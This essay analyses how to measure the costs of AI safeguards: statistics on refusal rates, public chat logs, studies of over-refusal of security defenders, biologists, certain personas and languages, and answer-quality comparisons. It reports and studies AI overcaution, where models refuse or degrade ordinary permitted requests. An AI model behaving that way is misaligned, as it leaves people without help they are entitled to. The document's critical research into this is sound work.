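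A bigger problem is that the 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figure counts queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. If conversations averaged eight queries and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect 0.4% of conversations, which is no improvement on 0.38%. Flags probably cluster within conversations, so the true share would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

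The constitutions and thresholds also differ. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design with CBRN rules, set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, and measured a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic. The final system's 0.05% is about 32% lower. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so its main gains were in compute and resistance to attack. The drop would be about 97% if measured from the 2025 CBRN version's 1.74%. The 32% figure seems the fairest of the three because both rates come from production queries and both systems target CBRN material.

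Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused and don't mention removing harmful ones. The figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of queries the classifier wrongly flagged. If half the flags were correct, that share was about 0.025%. Neither figure includes Claude's own refusals.

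### What 5,000 conversations can show

Assume that the unguarded model refuses 1% of conversations and the guarded one 1.38%, and that each rate comes from a separate random sample of 5,000. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.0099 + 0.0136) / 5,000] ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.22 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.8 points. This fits Anthropic's statement that the rise was not significant, but it is equally compatible with a cost twice as large as the one reported.

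A test of this size would detect a true rise of 0.38 points only about 42% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0136) / 0.0038² ≈ 12,800

conversations in each arm.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a safeguard is harmless, especially in a small sample. To show that, a developer must set the largest acceptable rise in advance and find that the confidence interval lies entirely below it. When Sharma and colleagues chose their classifier thresholds, they allowed at most 0.5 points of extra false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations. With the assumptions above, two samples of 5,000 couldn't show that the rise on Claude.ai was below even that limit.

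Measuring very low rates requires much larger samples. If a safeguard refuses none of 5,000 requests, the true rate could still be near 0.06%, because at that rate a sample of 5,000 contains no refusals about 5% of the time. For any sample with no refusals, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this approximate upper limit. On a service with ten million daily requests, 0.06% is 6,000 refusals a day. To estimate a rate of 0.05% with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a developer needs about 100 flags, which takes about 200,000 queries. A month of production traffic can easily supply that many, which is a good reason to use a shadow deployment at these rates.

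### Why pairing helps

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons, which here means running the same conversations with and without the safeguard. Separate samples give a less precise comparison, because one may by chance contain more requests that any model would refuse. If b of the n conversations end in refusal only with the safeguard and c only without it, the refusal rate rises by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. Conversations that both systems answer, or both refuse, add nothing to the error.

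A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. If the classifiers only check answers that the unguarded model has already given, they can only add blocks, so b is 19 and c is 0. The standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.09 points, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points, and about 2,100 conversations are enough for 80% power. If the model writes new answers for each run, chance refusals add to both b and c, and the advantage shrinks. With b at 39 and c at 20, for example, the standard error is 0.15 points and 80% power takes about 6,400 conversations.

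Sharma and colleagues seem to have used the same 5,000 conversations for both systems but calculated error bars as if each rate came from a separate sample. If so, "not statistically significant" probably reflects the choice of test more than the evidence. The phrase is also slightly odd for a classifier, because any classifier that blocks answers the model would have given must raise the refusal rate, and the size of the increase is what matters.

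These calculations all treat conversations as independent, but real logs contain many conversations from the same people. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines 450 WildChat conversations for replies such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". These replies appeared in 36.0% of conversations with GPT-3.5 and 27.2% of those with GPT-4. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant after accounting for conversations from the same internet address (p = 0.079). A developer that can link conversations to user accounts can avoid most of this problem by sampling one conversation per user, or by resampling whole users when it calculates the error.

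### Rare subjects, other products and private logs

The refusal rate for one subject can be high even when the average is low. Sharma and colleagues drew 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Without classifiers, the model refused 3.6% of them. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the average rise on Claude.ai. They also wrongly flagged harder chemistry exam questions as weapons work more often, with a false-positive rate of 1.50% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

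If chemistry made up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about 50 on the subject, with one or two extra blocks among them, which is too few to reveal a problem. The usual remedy is to sample rare subjects more heavily, report each one separately, and weight the results by traffic share to get the overall average.

Rates don't transfer well between products either. Cunningham and colleagues set their single-classifier design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The 2025 sample covered free and Pro users of one chat service, so it doesn't cover a company that used the model through Anthropic's API, perhaps only for chemistry.

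Outsiders can't check any of these figures, because the conversations are private and should remain so. The developer therefore chooses the sample, the rule for harmfulness and the month, all of which affect how good its product looks. It could publish more without exposing anyone, such as the number of requests and users in the sample, the number of flags, and the share of flags that human readers judged correct. That share would resolve most of the doubt about what the 0.05% figure means.

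### People who stop asking

Refusals change what users ask later, which changes the log. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a month, 100 of them about toxins, and wrongly refuses 50 of those 100. Its over-refusal rate is 0.5%. The people who made the 50 refused requests stop asking about toxins, so the next month the service gets only 50 requests on the subject and refuses 25 of them. The over-refusal rate has halved to about 0.25% with no change to the safeguard, even though more people now go without help.

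There is some evidence that refusals make users less likely to continue a conversation. Language models have some randomness, so they sometimes refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt. The data came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log. He had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and log. A refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six.

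The adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one open model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that gap to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Other users persist after a refusal. In the one group where refusals seemed to increase further messages (by 8 points, with a wide margin of error), 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Such retries raise the measured refusal rate, while users who give up lower it, and the net effect probably differs between products.

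Kireyev's estimates are an imperfect measure of over-refusal. He studied only prompts with some sign of risk, and many of the refusals may have been correct. He also followed each user only within a single conversation, so someone who left and asked again the next day counts as having stopped. For the same reason, he could not measure whether people avoid a subject for months after a refusal.

Research on habits makes it plausible that an early refusal could lead to lasting avoidance of a topic, but doesn't demonstrate it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that their ways of phrasing requests settled within a handful of sessions. People who varied their early phrasing more also stayed longer, though the paper doesn't claim that one caused the other. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed about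 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed little over six months, while the population changed about three times as much because new users behaved differently. Someone who learns from an early refusal that a chatbot is useless for toxicology may not try again, and logs don't record the questions that person never asks.

Users may change what they ask to avoid a safeguard. A developer can limit this effect by replaying conversations from before the safeguard's launch. A shadow deployment also helps, because users can't react to flags that have no effect. Neither method fully works if an earlier safeguard was already blocking the same subjects. The most reliable method is to leave the safeguard off for a random group of users and compare what they ask over several months with what other users ask, but few developers would want to do that with a safeguard against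 chemical weapons.

### Public chat logs

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on two public logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. It collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, along with times, rough locations and hashed IP addresses, which help to link conversations from the same user. A later release extends to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 through a public demonstration of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

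These logs contain real requests in their original wording, and anyone can replay them and publish the method. Unlike private logs, they let outsiders compare different companies' safeguards on the same conversations. In both of its papers, Anthropic set classifier thresholds on WildChat, so a low false-positive rate on WildChat partly reflects that tuning and is weak evidence about other users.

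The people in these logs are unusual. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat through Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that it over-represents highly proficient users. During their study period, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in Bing Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat, where requests to write text rose to 55%. WildChat also contains many prompts with identical templates, which look more like automated jobs than conversations. Before their analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total, that came from 3,099 addresses, many of them probably shared networks.

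LMSYS-Chat-1M is even further from everyday use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes its conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, often opening with adversarial or explicit prompts. A refusal rate from this log would mix over-refusals with many correct refusals. The log also has no user identifiers or timestamps, so researchers can't tell whether a hundred similar prompts came from a hundred people or from one. Its subjects also differ from WildChat's. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, shows a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. A classifier for chemical weapons could easily look worse on LMSYS-Chat-1M than on WildChat.

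Datasets that rely on users' consent probably leave out many of the people a safeguard is most likely to affect. A doctor with a question about a patient's overdose, or a company working on an unpublished drug, has good reason not to donate the conversation to a public dataset. The standard release of WildChat also omits conversations that a moderation system flagged, so Kireyev had to use a restricted version that includes them. He expected most refusals in these conversations, so testing a safeguard on the standard release will probably reveal fewer false positives than the original users would have encountered.

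## Requests from professionals and groups who are refused more often

Some people's ordinary work looks like misuse. A security analyst may ask how a piece of malware survives a restart, and so may someone who wants to write malware. Others ask harmless questions in a way that affects the reply, for example by writing in another language or describing themselves first. Safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness far more for these groups than for the average user. Small groups barely affect a traffic-weighted average, so a developer has to test their requests separately to detect this.

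### The cyber defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers, all at Scale AI, counted every request as benign because it came from the competition, including alarming ones such as a student's request for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

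The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The totals imply that each conversation involved only one of the three models, so different prompts could account for part of the difference in their refusal rates.

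The paper counts flat refusals, softer deflections and "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable detail, as refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the paper, contradicts this by calling the 12.2% "outright refusal" and saying that degraded answers are additional. In practice, the researchers searched replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "could be misused for", so a vague answer with no such phrase would probably count as help.

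Three of the authors checked the search by labelling 200 replies. The search marked 50% as refusals and the authors 35%, with agreement on 80%, which means the search wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed 5 refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but they may not be. Half of this sample was flagged, compared with 12.2% of the full data, so flagged replies were probably oversampled. If so, applying the sample's error rates for flagged and unflagged replies to the full data gives a refusal rate of about 12.3%, almost the same as the search found.

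The comparison between tasks is less reliable. One of the search phrases is "potentially malicious", which a good answer about malware could easily contain. The paper's text also gives only percentages for each task, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

The best-known result is that the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups contain different prompts, although the paper calls them semantically equivalent. The published figures imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the words and that these account for 36 of the 291 refusals, so about seven in eight refusals were of prompts without them.

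The general subject of a request seems to matter more than any short list of words, although the post attributes refusals to "surface-level lexical cues". In the paper's analysis, a classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted refusals fairly well, with an AUC of 0.827 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier that used only the attack words and statements of authorization scored 0.572. The paper describes a test of team refusal rates against competition scores but reports no outcome, so it is unknown whether refusals hurt the students' results.

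### Biologists and newer models

Many newer models treat specialists better than the three in the competition study, which all date from 2024, but some of the most capable don't. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, the benign prompts concern human proteins with no biosecurity flags. The 19 models refused an average of 20.0% of these prompts, but their rates varied widely. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and none of the remaining 13 models refused more than 6%.

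Refusals also vary by task within the profession. The Claude models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% with Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, the latest model. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals did not improve detection on this test.

### Stating a reason can backfire

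Campbell's team expected defenders to get more help if they said they were authorized. Instead, the models refused 21.8% of prompts with some sign of authorization and 11.6% of the rest. The signs included clear statements such as "blue team" (the defending side) and weaker ones such as "our network". Prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorization had the highest refusal rate, 50.0%, but this may come from only ten prompts, since the published numbers fit five refusals out of ten.

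People may be more likely to explain themselves when they ask for something risky, so this comparison can't show that the explanation caused the refusals. To test that, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused prompts without the authorization, and the refusal rate for this group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but they mention no control in which they sent the original wording again. If they retried only refused prompts, the rate could only fall, and some prompts would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

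*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It adds a supreme-court context to prompts from OR-Bench and leaves the requests unchanged. With this prefix, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of prompts in the sexual category rose from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. Gemma 4 E4B's rose only from 3% to 6% in French and from 2% to 7% in German, and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the prefix. These are small models that an institution can run on its own computers, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Doubts about OR-Bench's labels matter less here, because both conditions use the same prompts.

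### The same question from different people

Two experiments from 2024 kept the request the same and changed who seemed to be asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) had ChatGPT write short biographies for members of various groups, then put each biography before a sensitive request to GPT-3.5. The model tended to refuse political arguments that the supposed user would dislike. It refused right-leaning requests 76% of the time for liberals and 44% for conservatives, and left-leaning requests 40% of the time for liberals and 68% for conservatives.

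GPT-3.5 also refused requests for restricted information more often when the biography described a woman rather than a man, or an Asian American rather than someone of another ethnicity. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, got more refusals than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 to 10 points depending on the type of request. But Li and colleagues found that two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce different refusal rates on restricted information, so some of the demographic gaps may come from details of five particular biographies. The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some personas and answered for others, which exaggerates the gaps. Many of the requests were also not clearly benign.

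Science exam questions are a better test of over-refusal. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used 1,000 of them and 817 questions about common misconceptions. All were multiple-choice, and a reply that chose no option counted as a refusal. The table shows the refusal rate for each biography placed before the questions.

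| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| US, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Neither a foreign background nor less education raised Claude's refusal rate much by itself, but the two together roughly tripled it. Claude refused to tell a Russian villager which kind of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" when there was no biography. Answers got worse too. In one comparison, Claude's score on the science questions fell from 95.6% without a biography to 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. (Refusals count as wrong answers here, so they explain part of the drop.)

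Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures. One describes Alexei, a Russian villager who fishes, repairs old cars and writes in broken English. Some of Claude's replies were also in broken English, as if it were playing the character in the biography. Such a reply would be condescending to a real user, but real users seldom introduce themselves this way, so the size of the effect in normal use is unknown.

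*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the closest study to a replication, suggests that such effects vary a lot between models. It tested 15 personas on 16 open models. When models were asked to rate how offensive a text was, the average refusal rate across personas fell from 87.36% for Llama 2 13B to 0.10% for Llama 3.2 3B, but Gemma 2 9B still refused 13.18% of prompts with a persona and almost none without one. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Black and White personas drew the most refusals, so any mention of race may have been a trigger. However, the prompts asked how a person of a given kind would label a text and didn't present the persona as the user, so the study can't show whether newer models still treat users differently.

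### The same question in different languages

Researchers can vary language more naturally than identity, by translating a request. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o explicitly refused none of 400 plain medical questions in English, but six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). The newer GPT-5.4 gave about two refusals in 3,600 replies (0.06%) across nine languages.

*TukaBench* (2026) tests safe prompts with alarming wording in English and six African languages, and models often refused close to half of them. The clearer difference between languages was in answer quality, with more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages. A test that counted only refusals would miss most of that disadvantage. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models generally kept answering harmless prompts in languages with little training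 data. The main problem was that they often answered harmful ones too.

The languages in which models refuse most often differ between studies. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 2 models refused more in Japanese and Chinese than in French and Italian. When the task was to rewrite hate speech without the abuse, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found many more false refusals in Spanish than in Chinese. But *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT models refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese.

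Some current models still refuse much more often in one language than in another. *PowerBench* (2026) sent requests about shifting power in eight languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 11.8% in English and 27.6% in French, while Grok 4.3 refused 19.3% in Chinese and 35.1% in English. Gemma 4 31B's refusal rates varied no more than chance would produce. Some of these requests may deserve a refusal, so the gaps are evidence of inconsistency more than of over-refusal.

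### Claims that a model can't check

Attackers can also claim to be on the blue team. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because people use them in jailbreaks (attempts to get around a safeguard). Some of the refusals in their data may therefore be intended.

A claim of authorization can be a sign of bad intent. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask for a password-testing tool are attackers, and that half of the attackers claim authorization but only 5% of the honest users do. About 9% of the people who make the claim would then be attackers, compared with 1% of everyone who asks. That would justify some extra caution, although if a model refused everyone who made the claim, about ten out of every eleven people it refused would be honest. The 5% is close to the share of competition prompts with any sign of authorization. The 1% and the half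 are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figures.

One weakness of this defence is that if dropping the claim makes a refusal less likely, attackers can drop it as easily as anyone else. The extra caution then mainly affects honest people who don't know to leave the claim out. It would make more sense for a model to give an unverified claim little weight either way and judge the request by how much harm the answer could do.

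Campbell's post proposes treating authorization as a system signal rather than text in a prompt. For example, a provider could verify a security team once and attach that status to the team's account. This would help established companies most. Students, freelancers and researchers without an institution would find it harder to prove who they are, and the competitors in this study might well be among them.

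The argument about impostors does little to justify the gaps between identity groups. A developer might reasonably want a model to be more cautious with a 13-year-old, but has no similar reason to withhold a school science answer from a Russian villager.

### How large the affected group is

Subgroup tests can show which users a safeguard hinders, but not how many such users there are or what they usually ask. At the competition's refusal rates, a security analyst whose requests were 80% log analysis, 10% malware analysis and 10% system hardening would be refused 7.8% of the time. With a mix of 40%, 30% and 30%, the figure would be 23.4%. Students under live attack probably ask for different things than an analyst on a quiet shift, so the 12.2% average may not fit either.

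A developer can't easily find out how many defenders use its service, because prompts rarely reveal the user's occupation. Everyone in the competition data was a defender, yet only about one prompt in twenty contained even a weak sign of authorization.

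## Controlled comparisons of answer quality

Most of the tests so far count refusals, the easiest damage to see. A safeguard that refuses nothing can still make answers vaguer, wordier or wrong. A paired comparison can detect this if the tester labels what happened to each request and then scores the answers. However, one common way of averaging the scores can make a damaging safeguard look like an improvement.

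### Running the same requests twice

Both runs should use the same model, system prompt, sampling settings and conversation history, so that only the safeguard differs. A developer can easily switch off a filter, but testing safety training is much harder because the developer has to train a second model that differs only in its safety training. Yuan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a pair of experimental models, but outsiders usually have to compare one released model with another.

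Answers also vary by chance, so one answer per request isn't really enough. Yuan and colleagues generated four for each prompt.

Testers should label refusals before scoring answer quality, because a bad answer and a refusal are different problems even if both would get a low score. The labels also let testers compare each request across the two conditions and count how many requests lost an answer and how many gained one.

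Some answers can be checked directly, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Direct checking is the most reliable way to score quality, but it doesn't work for most of what people ask. Human raters can assess open-ended answers, but they are slow and are seldom the users who needed the answer, whose own ratings are a separate kind of evidence. Judge models can score thousands of answers cheaply, but they have their own biases. In every case, the scorer should not know which answer came from the guarded model.

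### The selection trap

Suppose a test has 100 benign requests, 80 easy and 20 hard. Without the safeguard, the model answers all of them and scores 9 on each easy request and 5 on each hard one, for a mean of 8.2. With the safeguard, it refuses 10 of the hard requests, and its other answers each score 0.2 lower. The mean for the answered requests is now (80 × 8.8 + 10 × 4.8) / 90, or about 8.36, which is higher than before even though 10 requests were refused and every remaining answer got slightly worse.

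| Measure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of answered requests | 8.20 | 8.36 | +0.16 |
| Mean of all requests, with refusals as 0 | 8.20 | 7.52 | −0.68 |
| Mean of the 90 requests answered in both conditions | 8.56 | 8.36 | −0.20 |

The average rises because refusals remove low-scoring requests from it. Safeguards often act on technical or sensitive requests, and models probably answer many of those less well even without safeguards, so this misleading rise is likely to be common.

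Counting refusals as 0 shows that the safeguard did damage, but it mixes lost answers with worse ones. Only the comparison of the 90 requests that the model answered both times recovers the true loss in quality of 0.2. If the unguarded model answers everything, the total change is

ΔQ = −r(q − v) + (1 − r)d

where r is the share of requests that the safeguard causes the model to refuse, q is the average score of those requests without the safeguard, v is the score for a refusal, and d is the average change on the rest. Here that is −0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.2), or −0.50 − 0.18 = −0.68. Refusals account for nearly three quarters of the damage.

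Setting v to 0 is a judgment call, because a refusal may have positive value if it points to a better source, or negative value if it ends an hour of work. The choice hardly matters in this example, because v would have to be 6.8 for the safeguard to break even, and the original answers scored only 5.

The paired comparison can also mislead, because it covers only the requests that still get an answer. Suppose instead that the safeguard lowers the score by 0.1 on each of 80 easy requests and by 2 on each of 20 hard ones. If it causes no refusals, the average loss is 0.48. If it also makes the model refuse half of the hard requests, the average loss on the remaining 90 is only 0.31, so the more restrictive safeguard appears to reduce quality less. Studies should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the paired difference, preferably with both split by type of request.

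### What judge models reward

Judge models tend to give longer answers higher scores, and a polite, careful tone can also raise the score. This is a particular problem for tests of safeguards, because safeguards often change the length and tone of answers. For example, a safeguard might add a 100-word warning that makes an answer sound more responsible without making it more useful. If the judge gives 0.1 extra points for every 50 words, the warning will hide a loss of 0.2 points in the content. If a safeguard shortens answers instead, the same bias exaggerates the loss.

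Using the same requests in both conditions doesn't remove this bias, because the safeguard itself causes the difference in length. One useful check is to add a stock warning to answers from the unguarded model and have the judge score them again. The content hasn't changed, so if the warning is irrelevant to the request, a higher score is a sign of bias. Another method is to fit a line to the paired differences:

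dᵢ = a + b(L′ᵢ − Lᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the change in score for request i, and Lᵢ and L′ᵢ are the lengths of its answer without and with the safeguard. The intercept a estimates the change in quality for answers of equal length. If the safeguard lowers quality by cutting useful detail, however, adjusting for length will hide some of that loss. It is probably best to report both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

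The judge's instructions also matter. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, told their judge to write its own answer first and then to favour replies that were helpful, relevant and concise. Yuan and colleagues told their judge to set safety aside and to reserve the top score for an answer that addresses the question fully and "in detail". Asking for detail seems more likely to reward padding than asking for concise answers, which should discourage it.

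Comparing the judge model's labels with human ones is a basic precaution. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used a judge model to separate real compliance from "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overly cautious replies. Its labels agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). But sorting replies into two groups is easier than rating their quality, so a judge that sorts well could still rate quality badly.

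### Labels that separate good answers from useless ones

A single refusal rate doesn't measure differences in quality between answers. The pretraining study by Sam and colleagues instead used four labels. They trained small 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied when they added safety material, including rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals, to the training text. They added it from the start for some models and after 20% or 60% of training for others, and trained one group only on safe text.

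The researchers then gave the models everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each reply as compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. With ordinary sampling, models complied slightly more often if they had received the safety material earlier.

The results were less clear with SafeBeam, a method that writes ten candidate replies in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to turn harmful. It relies on a tag that the models had learned to associate with harmful text, and it required a fifth label for replies that ended because the tag appeared. Under SafeBeam, models that were given the safety material earlier refused slightly more, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that early training made the tag more accurate, so SafeBeam filtered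 more precisely.

That may be right, but the selection trap could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives 70 helpful answers, 20 unhelpful ones and 10 refusals. About 78% of its answers are helpful. If 5 of the unhelpful answers become refusals, the figure rises to 82%, though nobody gets more help. The share of all requests that get a helpful answer stays at 70%, so that is the better number to compare. The models were also trained separately, which makes it harder to follow what happens to each request.

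In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) chose labels to study how a user's stated feelings change a model's response. They put a sentence about the user's feelings before each request and compared a calm version with a distressed one. For example, when asked for a story about a character who uses heroin, Qwen3-8B wrote it if the user claimed to feel calm, but refused and suggested professional support if the user claimed to feel anxious. Across the benign requests, distress raised the average refusal rate from 6.3% to 22.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 17.2% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

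The researchers then steered the models' internal states away from refusal. This intervention is meant to undo the side effects of safety training, but the method of comparison is the same. They sorted the replies to 128 benign requests expressing distress into direct answers, empathetic answers, empathetic deflections (sympathy with no answer) and refusals. The first two kinds count as substantive.

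| Model | Substantive answers before | After | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | Unanswered requests that got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 of 128 | 112 of 128 | 10.9 (5.5 to 17.2) | 15 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 110 of 128 | 119 of 128 | 7.0 (3.1 to 11.7) | 9 of 18 |

Only one request across both models went from answered to unanswered. Because the researchers compared each request under both conditions, 128 requests were enough to show a clear gain.

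The refusal rates alone would have made the method look better on Qwen3-8B. The published percentages imply that refusals fell by 17, from 27 to 10, but only 9 more requests got a substantive answer. Under the four-way labels, there were only 18 non-answers of any kind at the start, fewer than the 27 refusals, so the two counts must have used different standards. The paper's headline refusal rates probably count some helpful replies as refusals.

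Tone changed too. Of the replies that were empathetic at first, 9 of 30 from Llama and 18 of 61 from Qwen became direct answers. These changes don't affect the count of substantive answers. Some users would welcome a quicker answer, but others might find it cold after saying they were overwhelmed.

A cruder version of the steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's benign refusal rate to 1.56%, compared with 7.29% for the final method, and the model still complied with no harmful requests. But its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU dropped from 58.4% to 24.1%, about the 25% expected from random guessing. Anyone who looked only at refusals and harmful compliance would have picked the cruder version.

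### Interfering with every word

Hu and colleagues found a similar collapse when they tested contrastive decoding, a method that changes how a model chooses its words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Contrastive decoding subtracts some of the scores of a second, undesirable model:

l′ = l₁ − αl₂

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the second was an uncensored copy with a system prompt to obey every command. Subtracting the second model's scores from the main model's should make harmful continuations less likely, and α sets the strength of the effect.

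The questions came from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing safety. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

This is probably because an uncensored model is still good at English. It gives most words similar scores to the main model, so subtracting its scores at full strength cancels much of the preference for fluent and relevant text. Some of the apparent gain in safety may also come from this loss of fluency and relevance, because the classifier that detected harmful answers was told to ignore vague ones, and an incoherent answer to a dangerous question is of little use.

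This test avoids the selection problem because Hu and colleagues chose the requests based on the unmodified model's answers, so the average covered the same requests at every strength. But a request counted as "needing no intervention" if the original answer was harmless, so the group could include harmful requests that the model had properly refused. The fall therefore isn't a direct measure of what would happen to benign requests.

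The quality score is also a win rate, which measures how often an answer beats a competing one but not by how much. GPT-4o both wrote the competing answers and judged the comparisons. A score near 0 means the judge almost never chose Qwen's answer, which could happen even if every answer were only slightly worse. The starting score of 64.5 is surprisingly high for such a small model, so the judge may have been favouring something unusual on these prompts. These problems do not suggest that the collapse is an artefact, since the competing answers stayed the same throughout, but they make its size hard to interpret.

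CARE, the method the paper proposes, intervenes only when a guard model detects harmful text. It then deletes the last few dozen tokens and rewrites them. The table shows results for all requests, including the harmful ones.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token, full strength | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Rewriting flagged text with no other change | 10.06% | 58.34 |
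| Rewriting flagged text with contrastive decoding, full strength | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Rewriting flagged text after a self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Limiting the intervention to flagged text preserves most of the quality and is also safer. The self-criticism version scores 2.4 points lower on quality than simply rewriting the flagged text, and the contrastive version scores 8.7 points lower.

A score for the finished text doesn't measure delay, which users would also notice. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens so that it can rewrite them, which means every user waits for 40 tokens before seeing anything, even if the guard never raises an alarm. With rewrites included, the average wait in the self-criticism version was about 57 tokens. Larger buffers reduced harmful answers further, to around 1% at a wait of 120 tokens, but quality gradually declined.

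The self-criticism also becomes part of the reply, and its standard opening is an apology. If the guard raised a false alarm, a person who asked a harmless question could get a good answer interrupted halfway by an apology for being harmful. If false alarms were rare, an average over all requests could easily hide this.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

Safe-completion training is meant to reduce the damage that refusals do. In conventional refusal training, a model learns to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's newer method rewards the answer instead. Two automated scorers rate its helpfulness, h, and its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

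r = h × s

The model gets no reward for an unsafe answer, however helpful, and little for a bare refusal. It therefore learns to help as much as the policy allows, for example by giving general information or suggesting a safer alternative.

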